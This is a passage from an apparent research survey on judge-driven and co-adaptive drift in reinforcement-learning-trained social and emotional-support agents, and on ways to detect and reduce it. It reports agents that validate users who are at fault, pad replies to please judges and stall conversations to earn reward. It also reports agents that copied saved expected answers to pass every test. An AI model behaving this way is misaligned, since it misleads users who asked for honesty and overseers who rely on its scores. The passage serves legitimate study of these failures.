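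Agents released by other teams show a similar pattern. According to both judges, five of the six usable agents trained for empathy were more likely than their base models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The rise was 3 to 6 points for RLVER's GRPO agent and 34 points for Kardia-R1 (Qwen3.6's labels). Zhang, Xie and colleagues had predicted that two particular agents would show the effect, but only one clearly did. The agents differ from their base models in data, reward and algorithm, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

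The controlled evidence is stronger but narrow. It comes from one family of simulated users and mostly from one 7-billion-parameter model. The training conversations were in Chinese and had several turns, while the test used single replies to English posts. The effect also depends on simulated validation-seekers rewarding agreement more than they reward other replies, which another simulator might do less.

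### Tone and substance

Suppose someone asks whether it was wrong to cancel on a friend an hour before her wedding. An agent could answer in three ways:

- Cancelling that late was unfair to her.
- You sound exhausted, and I can see why you couldn't face it. Cancelling that late was still unfair to her.
- You sound exhausted, and you did what you had to do. You have nothing to apologise for.

Training that moves an agent from the first answer to the second makes its tone kinder but keeps the verdict the same. Training that moves it from the second to the third changes the substance of what the agent is willing to tell the user. Judge-driven drift can do either. The second and third answers are about equally long and warm.

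Most examples in earlier experiments concerned tone, such as the excessive politeness in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), an agent trained only on the quality of its supportive replies scored well for empathy but repeated the same supportive tactics from one turn to the next. The repetition is tiresome, but the user may still get sound advice.

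Rewarding tone can also damage substance. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to tell human replies from machine ones. When it learned from replies without the surrounding conversation, it relied too heavily on style, which led to replies that sounded human but didn't make consistent sense. They addressed this partly by giving the reward model the conversation as well.

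A change in substance can take very little movement in the language. Going from endorsing 34% of posters at fault to endorsing 50% requires a KL divergence of at least

0.5 × ln(0.50/0.34) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.66) ≈ 0.05 nats

which is far less than the 2.3 nats in the padding example. Real training changes the wording as well, so the actual figure will be higher. But as with padding, a KL penalty does little to hold back endorsements, which the untrained model already writes often. The runs with more validation-seekers did move further from the starting model, yet distance alone didn't explain the effect. At the same distance, a larger share of validation-seekers still meant more endorsement.

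Tests of tone can miss the change. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the untrained model scored 50.3 and the trained ones scored between 48 and 58, with no relation between their order and the share of validation-seekers. A standard measure of validation didn't rise either, because most warm replies that name the fault also count as validation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found the shift only because they knew which posters were at fault and looked at those cases separately.

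An easy promise, like Alex's offer of a salad tomorrow, is also a matter of substance, however friendly the wording.

### Would real users give the same reward?

Neither Wang, Ma and colleagues nor Zhang, Xie and colleagues had real users talk to their agents, so the evidence is indirect. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) analysed 672 conversations between people and AI assistants. The more empathy people perceived, the more satisfied they were (a correlation of 0.64). But they wanted much more empathy when dealing with distress or personal problems than when learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. A reward for warmth would therefore match what people want in some conversations and produce too much warmth in others. The correlation doesn't show that empathy caused the satisfaction, because people may also find an assistant more understanding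 after it has solved their problem.

Simulated users seem easier to please than real ones. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) describes them as often cooperative, open about their problems and ready to accept support within a few turns, which can make an agent look better than it is. *OdysSim* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in customer-service dialogues. Some of the models most heavily trained as assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the worst at behaving like real users, which fits with their agreeable way of talking. Customer service is very different from emotional support, but a model trained to be an agreeable assistant may well also be agreeable when it plays someone in distress.

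A simulated user does harm in training when it overrates some replies more than others, as RLVER's ordinary user may do with general encouragement. Overrating every reply by the same amount does no harm. To measure the uneven overrating, researchers could have people with a real problem talk to the agent and report their mood after each reply, then compare those reports with the simulator's scores for the same replies.

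A simulator that passed this test might still not prevent the lower bar. Real people's reactions can also teach a model bad habits, as the chatbot that learned to say goodbye showed. People who want validation may be just as pleased to get it as the simulated user is, in which case the judge–human gap would be zero because the simulated user would be right about how people feel. The fault would lie in using the user's mood at the end of the conversation as the goal, since someone can leave happy without having learned that they owe a friend an apology. Asking people again a few weeks later, once they had acted on the reply, would better show whether it had helped.

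## How can the two kinds of drift and real improvement be told apart?

An agent's score can rise during training because it and its partner have adapted to each other, because the judge overrates its new way of talking, or because its conversations really are better. All three can happen in the same training run. The standard measure of language drift, a message's probability under a general language model, can't distinguish between them.

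### What a fluency score misses

Broken grammar and most private codes are improbable English, so a fluency score catches them. Stock courtesies are very probable English. Researchers often express the score as perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −total log probability / number of words )

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Suppose the words of a plain 12-word offer have an average log probability of −4, for a perplexity of about 55. If the agent adds 12 words of thanks that average −1.5, the average over all 24 words rises to −2.75 and perplexity drops to about 16, so the padded reply looks more fluent. The total log probability falls from −48 to −66, but adding 12 words of useful counter-offer would have lowered it too.

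Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that long texts tend to have lower perplexity than short ones, and that repeated passages lower it though they often add nothing. So *RangeSWA* (2026), a study of text generation outside dialogue, reports perplexity alongside the variety of words and the number of repeated four-word sequences. These counts would miss repeated thanks if an agent reworded them every turn, as with Naomi and Donovan.

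A fluency score can also fall when communication improves. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, the speaker that people understood best had an average log probability of −10.02. The captioning model it was built on scored higher, at −8.63, but people picked the right picture less often when it was the speaker.

### Changing the partner and the judge

A more informative test is to change the partner and the judge and see whether the gain survives:

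1. Keep a copy of the model from before training.
2. Have the old and the trained version each talk to the training partner and to a new partner, in the same scenarios.
3. Have the training judge and a new judge score every transcript.
4. For each combination of partner and judge, subtract the old version's average score from the trained version's.

If the gain comes from co-adaptive drift, it should shrink with a new partner, who doesn't know the pair's conventions. If it comes from judge-driven drift, it should shrink with a new judge. A real improvement should survive both changes. The scores in this example are invented:

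| Partner | Judge | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | Training judge | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| New partner | Training judge | 5.4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Training partner | New judge | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| New partner | New judge | 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

The trained agent's score rises from 7.0 to 7.2 with the new partner, but the old version's score rises more, so the gain from training shrinks by 0.2 points. It shrinks by 1.3 points with the new judge. Most of the gain therefore depends on the judge, and about 0.5 points could be real improvement.

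Here the two losses add up, since 2.0 − 0.2 − 1.3 leaves the 0.5 in the last row. They might not add up if one habit depends on both the partner and the judge. For example, mutual praise in self-play raises the score only if the partner praises back and the judge overrates praise, so changing either one could cut the gain from 2.0 to 0.2. Adding those two losses would give −1.6 when both are changed, but the gain would more likely stay near 0.2. The last row can therefore distinguish one habit that needs both the partner and the judge from two separate problems.

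Small samples make the test unreliable because each change in the gain combines four averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each average covers 28 separate conversations, the standard error of the change is about 0.76 points, far too large to detect a loss of 0.2. Changing the judge takes less work than changing the partner and is usually more precise, since both judges can score the same transcripts.

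Lazaridou and colleagues found a gain that disappeared with a new partner. They trained one speaker on captions and the game's reward at the same time. It succeeded 94% of the time with the listener it had trained with, compared with 77% for the captioning model. With a listener it hadn't trained with, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the captioning model. It also did worse than the captioning model with people.

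If an agent does worse with a new partner, however, that doesn't prove it has a private code. It may still speak plain English but have learned that its old partner gives way after the third request. Doing worse with a new judge is ambiguous too, because that judge has its own biases. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down padded answers, so their scores might hide a real improvement in an agent that had also become wordier.

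### Judges that make the same mistakes

The test can also make drift look like real improvement. If the new judge overrates the same features as the old one, the gain will appear under both judges. Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't rule this out.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of single-turn answers, each with a known better answer. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The effective number of independent judges is

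n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. For these three it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different developers (0.42) as between models from the same developer (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. A small model might therefore be a more independent second judge, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

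*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have done so 99.99% of the time.

Neither study tested style or dialogue, and a shared error inflates an agent's gain only if it favours the trained version over the old one. Still, these results show that a second judge's agreement can add very little evidence, which is another reason for caution about the five judges that favoured Yu and colleagues' agent. A loss with a new judge is stronger evidence of a problem than a surviving gain is of real improvement.

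### Human ratings on the same scale

People may not share the judge's bias, so they should rate both versions of the agent on the judge's scale without knowing which version they are reading. Researchers should then report how far the judge's scores are above or below people's and how well the two correlate.

In a pilot for *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn dialogue, the judge's empathy ratings again correlated closely with the human average, at 0.96 to 0.99 for three of the models tested. Across the whole pilot, though, the judge rated empathy 7.8 points out of 100 higher than people did, and this gap grew from 3.6 points in early turns to 10.0 in late ones. A trained agent could therefore look more empathetic to the judge just by having longer conversations. Comparing the two versions at the same point in the conversation would guard against that.

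The pilot had only five raters, who could see the judge's scores while rating. If seeing those scores drew their ratings towards the judge's, the true gap is larger.

Researchers also shouldn't use the same human ratings to tune a judge and to validate it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of software agents, the developers tuned a judge's prompt on a small set until the judge matched 80% of the human labels. With the same prompt, it matched 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

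Human ratings can't reveal a bias that people share with the judge, such as a liking for longer replies.

### Scores at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as a baseline model's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on single-turn answers:

P(model preferred) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh( (Lₘ − L_b) / s ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

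The subscripts m and b stand for the model and the baseline. The first term is the difference in their general strength. In the second, L is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh levels off, so a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. The third term lets the difficulty of an instruction, γₓ, affect the two models differently.

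After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities. If two models are equally strong and equally affected by difficulty, but one writes answers a standard deviation longer, then with φ = 0.8 (an invented value) the longer answers win about 65% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

The correction worked well in a direct test on the baseline model, a version of GPT-4. Against its own normal answers, the model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

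A developer could still game the corrected score by truncating a model's weak answers, because the regression would attribute those losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ to prevent this.

For SOTOPIA's numerical scores, researchers could use a linear regression that predicts the score from the agent version, the scenario and the number of words. This would need conversations of similar length from both versions. Yu and colleagues' fully trained agent wrote about twice as much per utterance as the imitation-only agent, so there may be few such conversations. If so, researchers would have to extrapolate from the regression to estimate how the judge would score trained conversations of ordinary length. Correcting for length can also remove credit for useful detail, and it doesn't correct for flattery that replaces other words without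 adding any.

### Taking the courtesies out

Researchers can test the effect of politeness directly by deleting the thanks, praise and stock sympathy from a finished conversation, keeping all the offers and facts, and having the judge score the edited version. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses a similar edit on customer-service transcripts to test an automated judge of service quality. A language model rewrites an agent's empathetic turn to be completely unemotional or overly emotional, with instructions not to change the facts or the level of formality.

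Rewriting can change more than its target. A model that removes thanks might also tidy the grammar, for example, and the judge might reward that. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, addresses this by rewriting twice. For courtesies, it would remove them in the first rewrite, restore them in the second, and compare the scores of the two rewritten versions. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its side effects should largely cancel out.

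Researchers would also have to check that the offers and facts were still present. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) used language models to edit doctors' replies to make them more empathetic, and separately measured whether the facts had stayed the same.

Deciding which courtesies are removable takes some care. *FIGS* (2026), a test of flattery in multi-turn dialogue, checks whether a reply with its warm words removed would still be addressed to this particular person or could have gone to anyone. Acknowledging the fear someone has just described would pass. Auditing the judge before training, as Lyu and colleagues did, could also show which phrases to test first.

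People should rate the edited conversations too, because courtesy has some value. If removing it lowers the judge's rating by 1.2 points and people's by 0.4 (invented figures), courtesy was inflating the judge's rating by 0.8 points. Researchers would then make the same edit to conversations from before training. If courtesy inflated the judge's ratings of those by only 0.2 points, training has added the other 0.6.

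This test can't show what courtesy did for the agent during the conversation. If Sophia shared the blanket because Naomi was kind, she still shares it in the edited version. Easy promises also remain after the edit, because they are offers.

The opposite kind of edit adds real faults to check whether a judge notices them. *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in SOTOPIA episodes, such as a character forgetting a commitment. Its judge scored the original above the damaged version 95% of the time on average. Faults like these are probably easier to notice than an unnecessary thank-you.

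### Outcomes that can be read off the dialogue

When two characters agree on a price, anyone can compare it with what each wanted, regardless of how politely they negotiated. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) describes a human player who needs $3,000 from a friend. The player remembers from an earlier conversation that the friend is a graphic designer and offers to help with her drawings in return for some of the earnings. The friend agrees to pay $2,000, or 67% of the goal, whereas the usual offer in this scenario would be about $500, or 17%.

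If training raises an agent's goal completion score but not the sums of money it obtains, the judge must be rewarding something else. This might be justified, since a goal can include staying friends.

A price can also be a misleading measure. One agent may name a price that the other never accepts, so Kang and colleagues have both agents record the agreement separately. An agent can get a good price by lying or because its partner concedes too easily, so researchers should still test the agent with different partners. Many social goals don't produce a number that researchers could use this way.

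### A checklist for long interactions

Goel and Zhu mainly studied what happens when the same two characters meet repeatedly. They linked 40 SOTOPIA-style episodes in sequence and gave each character a memory of the earlier ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 played the characters. GPT-4 judged the characters' believability and goal completion, but the models playing them were not trained on its scores.

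When Goel and Zhu read the transcripts, they found that GPT-4 was overrating believability, mostly late in the chain, when the characters' memories had become very long. It missed signs that the conversation was unnatural. They turned the failures they saw into eight yes-or-no items, which GPT-4 then had to answer for each character. Each failed item takes 5 points off the original score:

believability = max( original score − 5 × failed items, 0 )

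A character with an original score of 9 drops to 4 after one failure and to 0 after two.

To validate each item, Goel and Zhu sampled 50 episodes that GPT-4 had passed on it and 50 that GPT-4 had failed. A human annotator then judged all 100 in shuffled order. Precision is the share of GPT-4's passes that the annotator also passed. Recall is the share of the annotator's passes that GPT-4 also passed. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of episodes the annotator failed that GPT-4 also failed.

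| Item | Precision | Recall | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't repeat sentences | 0.96 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Stays true to the character's traits | 0.86 | 0.87 | 86% |
| Pursues the character's own goals | 0.96 | 0.78 | 95% |
| Leaves promptly once the goal is settled | 0.72 | 0.81 | 75% |
| Doesn't recite the private goal | 0.66 | 0.94 | 74% |
| Doesn't stall | 0.78 | 0.88 | 80% |
| Responds to what the other character said | 0.98 | 0.79 | 97% |
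| Begins in a way that fits the scene | 0.94 | 0.78 | 92% |

The published recall for the last item doesn't match its counts, which give 0.73. Recall and the share of failures caught depend on the sample's equal mix of passes and failures, so they could be quite different in ordinary use. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed.

The items on repetition and leaving promptly are the most relevant to judge-driven drift. Under GPT-4's instructions, a repeated sentiment counts as repetition even when the wording changes, as when a character says "I cannot wait to do this!" and looks forward to it again in the next turn. This rule would catch reworded enthusiasm that a count of repeated word sequences misses.

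GPT-4 was worse at spotting characters who stayed too long, missing 14 of the 56 cases the annotator found. This may be partly because the prompt defines 1 as a pass but also assigns a 1 to characters who keep talking for several turns after achieving their goal.

With the checklist, believability scores fell over the chain for all three models when they had full transcripts as memory, while human players' scores stayed high. Llama 3.1 couldn't replace GPT-4 as the judge because it barely distinguished good performances from bad ones. Goel and Zhu did not train the agents on these scores, so judge-driven drift can't have caused the failures. Checking an agent against the same items before and after training would show whether training makes the failures more common. Each item's failure rate would be more useful for this than the combined score, which drops to zero after any two failures.

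Gong and colleagues found an even less discriminating believability score in simulations of 60 days of everyday life. Using SOTOPIA's criteria, GPT-4.1 gave all ten characters exactly 9 out of 10 in each of five simulations. A different model judged between 22% and 74% of the actions to be near-duplicates of earlier ones. GPT-4.1 scored 3,600 actions at once without the characters' original profiles, and no people rated the simulations. But in one simulation, a simple text comparison found that 65% of the actions were exact repeats.

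## What reduces judge-driven drift, and at what cost?

Goel and Zhu used yes-or-no items to grade finished conversations. Researchers can also build such items into the reward, so an agent earns points for specific actions rather than for making a pleasant impression. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SocialRL* for agents with private social goals.

### Yes-or-no criteria for each turn

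After each of the agent's turns, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reads the scene, the characters, the agent's goal and the conversation so far. It writes two to four criteria for each of six dimensions and marks each criterion as passed or failed.

| Dimension | What the criteria check |
|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Whether the turn moves the agent towards its own goal |
| Strategic positioning | Whether the tactic suits the moment, such as holding firm or making a concrete offer |
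| Relational attunement | Whether the agent handles the other character's feelings and dignity well |
| Persona consistency | Whether the turn fits the agent's character |
| Contextual coherence | Whether the turn follows from the conversation without repeating it |
| Turn quality | Whether the turn is concise, natural and "not padded" |

The instructions forbid vague criteria such as "is good" and warn the model not to mistake the partner's approval for progress towards the goal. A dimension's score is the share of its criteria that the turn meets. Yu and colleagues also rewarded several dimensions but used a judge's general ratings.

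The weights of the six dimensions change with the stage of the conversation. They favour coherence, character and rapport in early turns, favour the goal and tactics in middle turns, and balance a proper ending with the relationship in late turns. Suppose goal and tactics together have a weight of 0.55 in the middle of a negotiation. A graceful thank-you that fails only those two scores 0.45, while a courteous offer that passes all six scores 1. With equal weights, the thank-you would score 0.67.

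The agent receives 0.3 times this process reward after each turn, plus an outcome reward after the last one. The judge counts a goal as achieved only if it finds a sentence in which the other character clearly agrees or makes a firm commitment. Polite but vague replies, such as "That sounds nice" without a concrete follow-up, count as failures. A firm promise counts as a success, although the judge can't check whether anyone keeps it.

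Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the agents with PPO instead of GRPO. They argue that GRPO suits dialogue badly because it compares against a group average, and the sixth turn may be an agreement in one conversation and a quarrel in another. With the same reward and GPT-5.5 as the partner, the PPO agent reached its goal in 63.3% of conversations, compared with 53.4% for the GRPO agent.

Across four trained models, four partners and four sets of tasks, goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, gained the most, and the other three averaged about 6.4 points. The gain also depended on the partner. With GPT-5.5 as the partner on SOTOPIA's hard tasks, Gemma's score fell from 7.05 to 6.22 out of 10, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 6.58 to 5.94.

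The researchers also removed parts of the reward for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, again with GPT-5.5 as the partner.

| Reward | Goals reached | Relationship change (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| All six dimensions, equal weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Without turn quality | 63.1% | 0.481 |
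| Full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |

The outcome reward alone achieved almost nothing, so most of the improvement came from the criteria for individual turns. Removing turn quality, the dimension that forbids padding, lowered the goal score by only 0.2 points. Turn quality may still have kept the replies short, since an agent can reach its goal in padded language. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not count words or courtesies, so we can't tell from their results whether the criteria changed the agents' style.

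### A polite agent that scores zero

In one scene, Ethan wants Benjamin to take his turns in a board game faster, without offending him. The untrained agent, playing Ethan, tells Benjamin to take his time. Benjamin then suggests a one-minute limit, and Ethan cheerfully agrees. The judge gives Ethan +0.6 for the relationship but 0 for his goal, because he never raised the problem or proposed anything.

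In the trained agent's version, Ethan proposes a timer, accepts Benjamin's suggestion of ninety seconds and adds "no deep dives". He scores 1 for his goal and, as before, +0.6 for the relationship. The strict test separates getting something done from being agreeable, which a general impression might not do. But Benjamin also opened this conversation differently, by inviting the others to call a timer if he stalled again, so training may not explain the whole difference. Ethan closes as formulaically as before, telling Benjamin to enjoy the game and have fun.

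Wang, Wang and colleagues say the trained agents still compromise too much, and propose a minimum result that an agent may not bargain away. Criteria for single turns may miss this problem because each small concession can look like a sensible tactic.

The reward also seems to favour long conversations, since it adds to the total every turn and never subtracts from it. An agent that passes 80% of its weighted criteria earns 0.24 per turn. In the researchers' settings, success is worth 1 and each turn's delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, so this agent's total is about 2.05 if it succeeds on turn 6 and about 2.78 if it succeeds on turn 12. A criterion against stalling lowers the reward for the extra turns but can't make it negative.

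### What the human audit leaves open

Three annotators checked the automatic scores on 100 dialogues. Their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.930 for goals and 0.946 for relationship change. For 497 individual turns, their ratings correlated with the process scores at 0.816. These correlations are much higher than those between GPT-4's ratings and people's in the original SOTOPIA study.

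A few errors could still account for much of the improvement if they all favoured the trained agent. Suppose the audit had covered 50 dialogues from before training and 50 from after, and the annotators had marked half of the 100 as successes. If the judge wrongly passed four of the trained agent's dialogues and made no other mistakes, its correlation with the annotators would be 0.92. Those four mistakes would add 8 points to the trained agent's success rate, almost as much as the reported average gain. Ruling this out would require the judge's and the annotators' average scores for each version.

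The method also takes a lot of computation. Training ran for 100 rounds of 1,060 conversations, most of them 10 to 20 turns long. If the model scored only the agent's turns, and these were half the total, it would still have written and checked criteria at least 530,000 times.

### Charging for length

A more direct remedy for padding is to subtract a cost for every token. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, included such a cost when they trained assistants to help with documents, code and maths. They scored a conversation as

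reward = task success − min( λ × tokens, 1 ) + interactivity

Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference, for example by running tests on the code. The token count covers everything the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty per token. A judge rates interactivity (how engaging the assistant is) from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues score a reply by simulating the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averaging the rewards of the resulting conversations. A question can therefore improve a reply's score by shortening the conversation. If a 30-token question prevents a 600-token rewrite, the conversation becomes 570 tokens shorter. A length penalty applied to each reply alone wouldn't count that reduction and could favour a curt answer that leaves the user to ask again.

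The token penalty is capped at 1, which keeps it from overwhelming the other terms. But at a rate of 0.0005 per token (an invented value), a conversation reaches the cap at 2,000 tokens, and any padding beyond that adds no further penalty.

The table compares Llama-3.1-8B before training with a version trained on preference pairs, including pairs from its own new conversations. All the users are simulated.

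| Task | Success before → after | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 → 36.8 | 2,490 → 2,000 | 46 → 92 |
| Code (tests passed) | 9.3% → 13.0% | 1,590 → 1,310 | 22 → 52 |
| Maths (correct answers) | 11.0% → 16.5% | 3,400 → 2,370 | 44 → 60 |

The assistant wrote less and succeeded more often, but the interactivity rating may have encouraged it to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. In a separate test of question answering, the assistant trained on code asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model, and on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. On documents, a version trained with PPO had a higher BLEU score (38.5) than the most interactive version, despite a lower interactivity score (78).

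Wu and colleagues also had 201 crowd workers each write a document with the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model, without knowing which. Compared with the untrained model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One user complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and one said the trained model asked for information they had already given.

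This is good evidence that real users benefited from the whole method. It doesn't show how much the token penalty contributed, because none of the tested versions removed only that penalty. The result also may not carry over to negotiating with people or comforting them, which differ from helping someone write.

The right length penalty depends on the judge. Suppose a judge overrates each extra word by 0.01 points and the researcher subtracts 0.02 points per word. The agent then loses points for padding, but also for any useful word worth less than 0.01 points to people, so it may drop explanations and kindnesses that they value slightly. If the judge already marks down padding, as Lukassen and colleagues found in the 2026 judges they tested, a length penalty would make the agent more curt.

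### Criteria that follow the user's needs

Someone in distress may need comfort first, then help understanding what happened, and finally practical advice. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model write a new rubric (a set of criteria) for every turn. The rubrics cover three kinds of empathy: understanding the situation, acknowledging feelings and helping the person move forward. The weight and detailed criteria for each kind change with the conversation.

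The researchers first trained the rubric writer on about 1,500 model-written examples. They then rewarded it for rubrics that scored human-preferred replies above the alternatives, using 2,800 pairs with three human judgements each, about 8,400 in all. They froze the rubric writer before using it to train the support agents, so its criteria still vary with the conversation, but it can't develop a shared code with the agent during training.

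These human preferences made a large difference. On the emotional-support test used for RLVER, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, an agent trained with the full system scored 91.4. When the rubric writer had only imitated examples, the agent scored 28.2, lower than RLVER's original agent at 46.5. Criteria that change every turn can evidently be worse than a fixed reward if the model writing them hasn't learned what people prefer. Using fixed criteria in the full system lowered the score to 41.6, and weighting the three kinds of empathy equally lowered it to 64.2.

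Huang and colleagues also tested their agents on EMPA, a benchmark of support over whole conversations, with three judges.

| Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 15.38 | 15.95 | 22.97 |
| RLVER | 26.05 | 14.65 | 19.19 |
| MICA | 52.10 | 28.11 | 25.42 |
| RLVER with changing rubrics | 95.77 | 83.54 | 38.44 |

The new agent ranks first under every judge, but its lead over MICA ranges from 13 points with GPT-5.5 to 55 with Gemini. The training judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is related to the judge that gave the highest score. But the lead is largest with Gemini, so this relationship can't be the only explanation for the improvement.

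The agent won even though all three judges on EQ-Bench 3 rated it less warm than MICA, with GPT-5.5 giving it 7.78 against MICA's 10.56. The rubric instructions also discourage formulaic displays of empathy and generic encouragement. Less warmth may suit some conversations, but a user who mainly wants comfort could find the agent cold.

Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology then compared single replies from the new agent, MICA and RLVER without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they chose the new agent 51.5% of the time, MICA 23.9% and RLVER 24.6%. They agreed that the new agent was best, but chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated MICA much higher than RLVER. Both results may be right, because a single reply can't show how well an agent supports someone over a whole conversation.

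Huang and colleagues did not test whether the agent tells users when they are at fault. A rubric that adapts to users' apparent needs might reward validation more just when a user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong.

Criteria can also become outdated as the agent changes. *EvoRS* (2026) reviews evidence that explicit criteria can reveal shortcuts to the model being trained, and that fixed criteria can miss new kinds of response the model develops. For example, a dialogue agent that loses points for saying thanks might switch to praise. Researchers would then need to add a criterion for praise, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* did for new forms of padding. They would also need to keep checking what replaces the praise.

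### Several judges, or one that keeps learning

Averaging the scores of several judges dilutes each judge's individual biases but doesn't remove the ones they share. If one of four judges gives a stock phrase two undeserved points, the average still rises by half a point.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested averaging several judges' scores on single-turn maths. The reward was the average log probability that three frozen models and the model being trained gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate an answer. This average fluctuated less than a single judge's reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Four judges also require more computation than one, and the experiment doesn't show whether a more varied group would have delayed the fall in accuracy.

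Another option is to regularly have people compare the agent's newest conversations, retrain the judge on those comparisons, and then continue training the agent. If the agent has started ending every turn with praise, the judge can learn from the new comparisons how much people value it. The drawback is that people must keep rating conversations as the agent changes.

*J-Zero* (2026) tries to avoid that drawback. One part of the system writes tasks, another answers them, and a judge that adapts along with them scores the answers. On RM-Bench, a fixed test of recognising the better answer, the judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain in chat (3.70 points). So the judge kept its general ability as it adapted. But this doesn't show that it stopped overrating the system's newest answers, because RM-Bench doesn't contain them.

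Retraining the judge without outside ratings risks passing the agent's flaws on to it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that rewards a model generates entirely by itself often fail to produce a reliable judge, and that human preference data remain necessary. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a related method for web-browsing agents that trains the reward model on the agent's own attempts. The paper still considers a judge's robustness under prolonged training an open problem.

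A changing judge can also make training less stable, because the same reply may earn different rewards in different rounds. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of chemistry models, kept its judge frozen to avoid this and to make clear where any improvement came from. It did not measure how much instability retraining the judge would have caused.

### Checking the outcome instead

The reward does not have to depend on how the conversation sounds when a program can check the result, as in the bargaining tasks of Hua and colleagues. A program-checked reward improved the larger policy in Wang's maths experiments.

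After 50 steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the two policies' randomly sampled answers were correct 13 and 23 percentage points more often. When each policy gave its most probable answer, accuracy rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither clearly above zero. The policies had mostly learned to give their usual answers more consistently. The same happened early in training with the program's check. A dialogue agent's average score could likewise rise because the agent produces its usual conversation more reliably, even if its best conversations don't improve.

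Grading programs can also give wrong scores if the agent can reach the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 tests on contract analysis, but the same skill passed 68.1% in an environment with no tools or saved files. Similarly, a bargaining agent should not be able to read its partner's private limit.

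An outcome reward doesn't determine what language the agent uses to achieve the outcome. The silent crewmates in *Among Us* also had a checkable outcome. Replacing the judge with a program can therefore remove the incentive for flattery but bring back the risk that agents develop a private code.

### Why remedies for private codes help less here

Developers usually guard against private codes by keeping the agent close to ordinary language. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model as part of the standard method, but recommends testing the final system with fresh human judgements. The earlier padding calculation showed that this penalty is far more effective against a private code than against a polite habit the model already has.

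If the starting model is already wordy, the KL penalty can hinder improvement. Suppose the model pads 80% of its replies. Raising that to 99% takes at least 0.18 nats of KL, while cutting it to 10% takes at least 1.15. At these minimums, the penalty would be about six times as large for removing most of the padding as for making it almost universal.

This is a realistic concern for social agents. After learning to imitate GPT-4o, Yu and colleagues' agent already used more than twice as many words per turn as human players, and a penalty for moving away from this imitation-trained model would preserve its wordy style.

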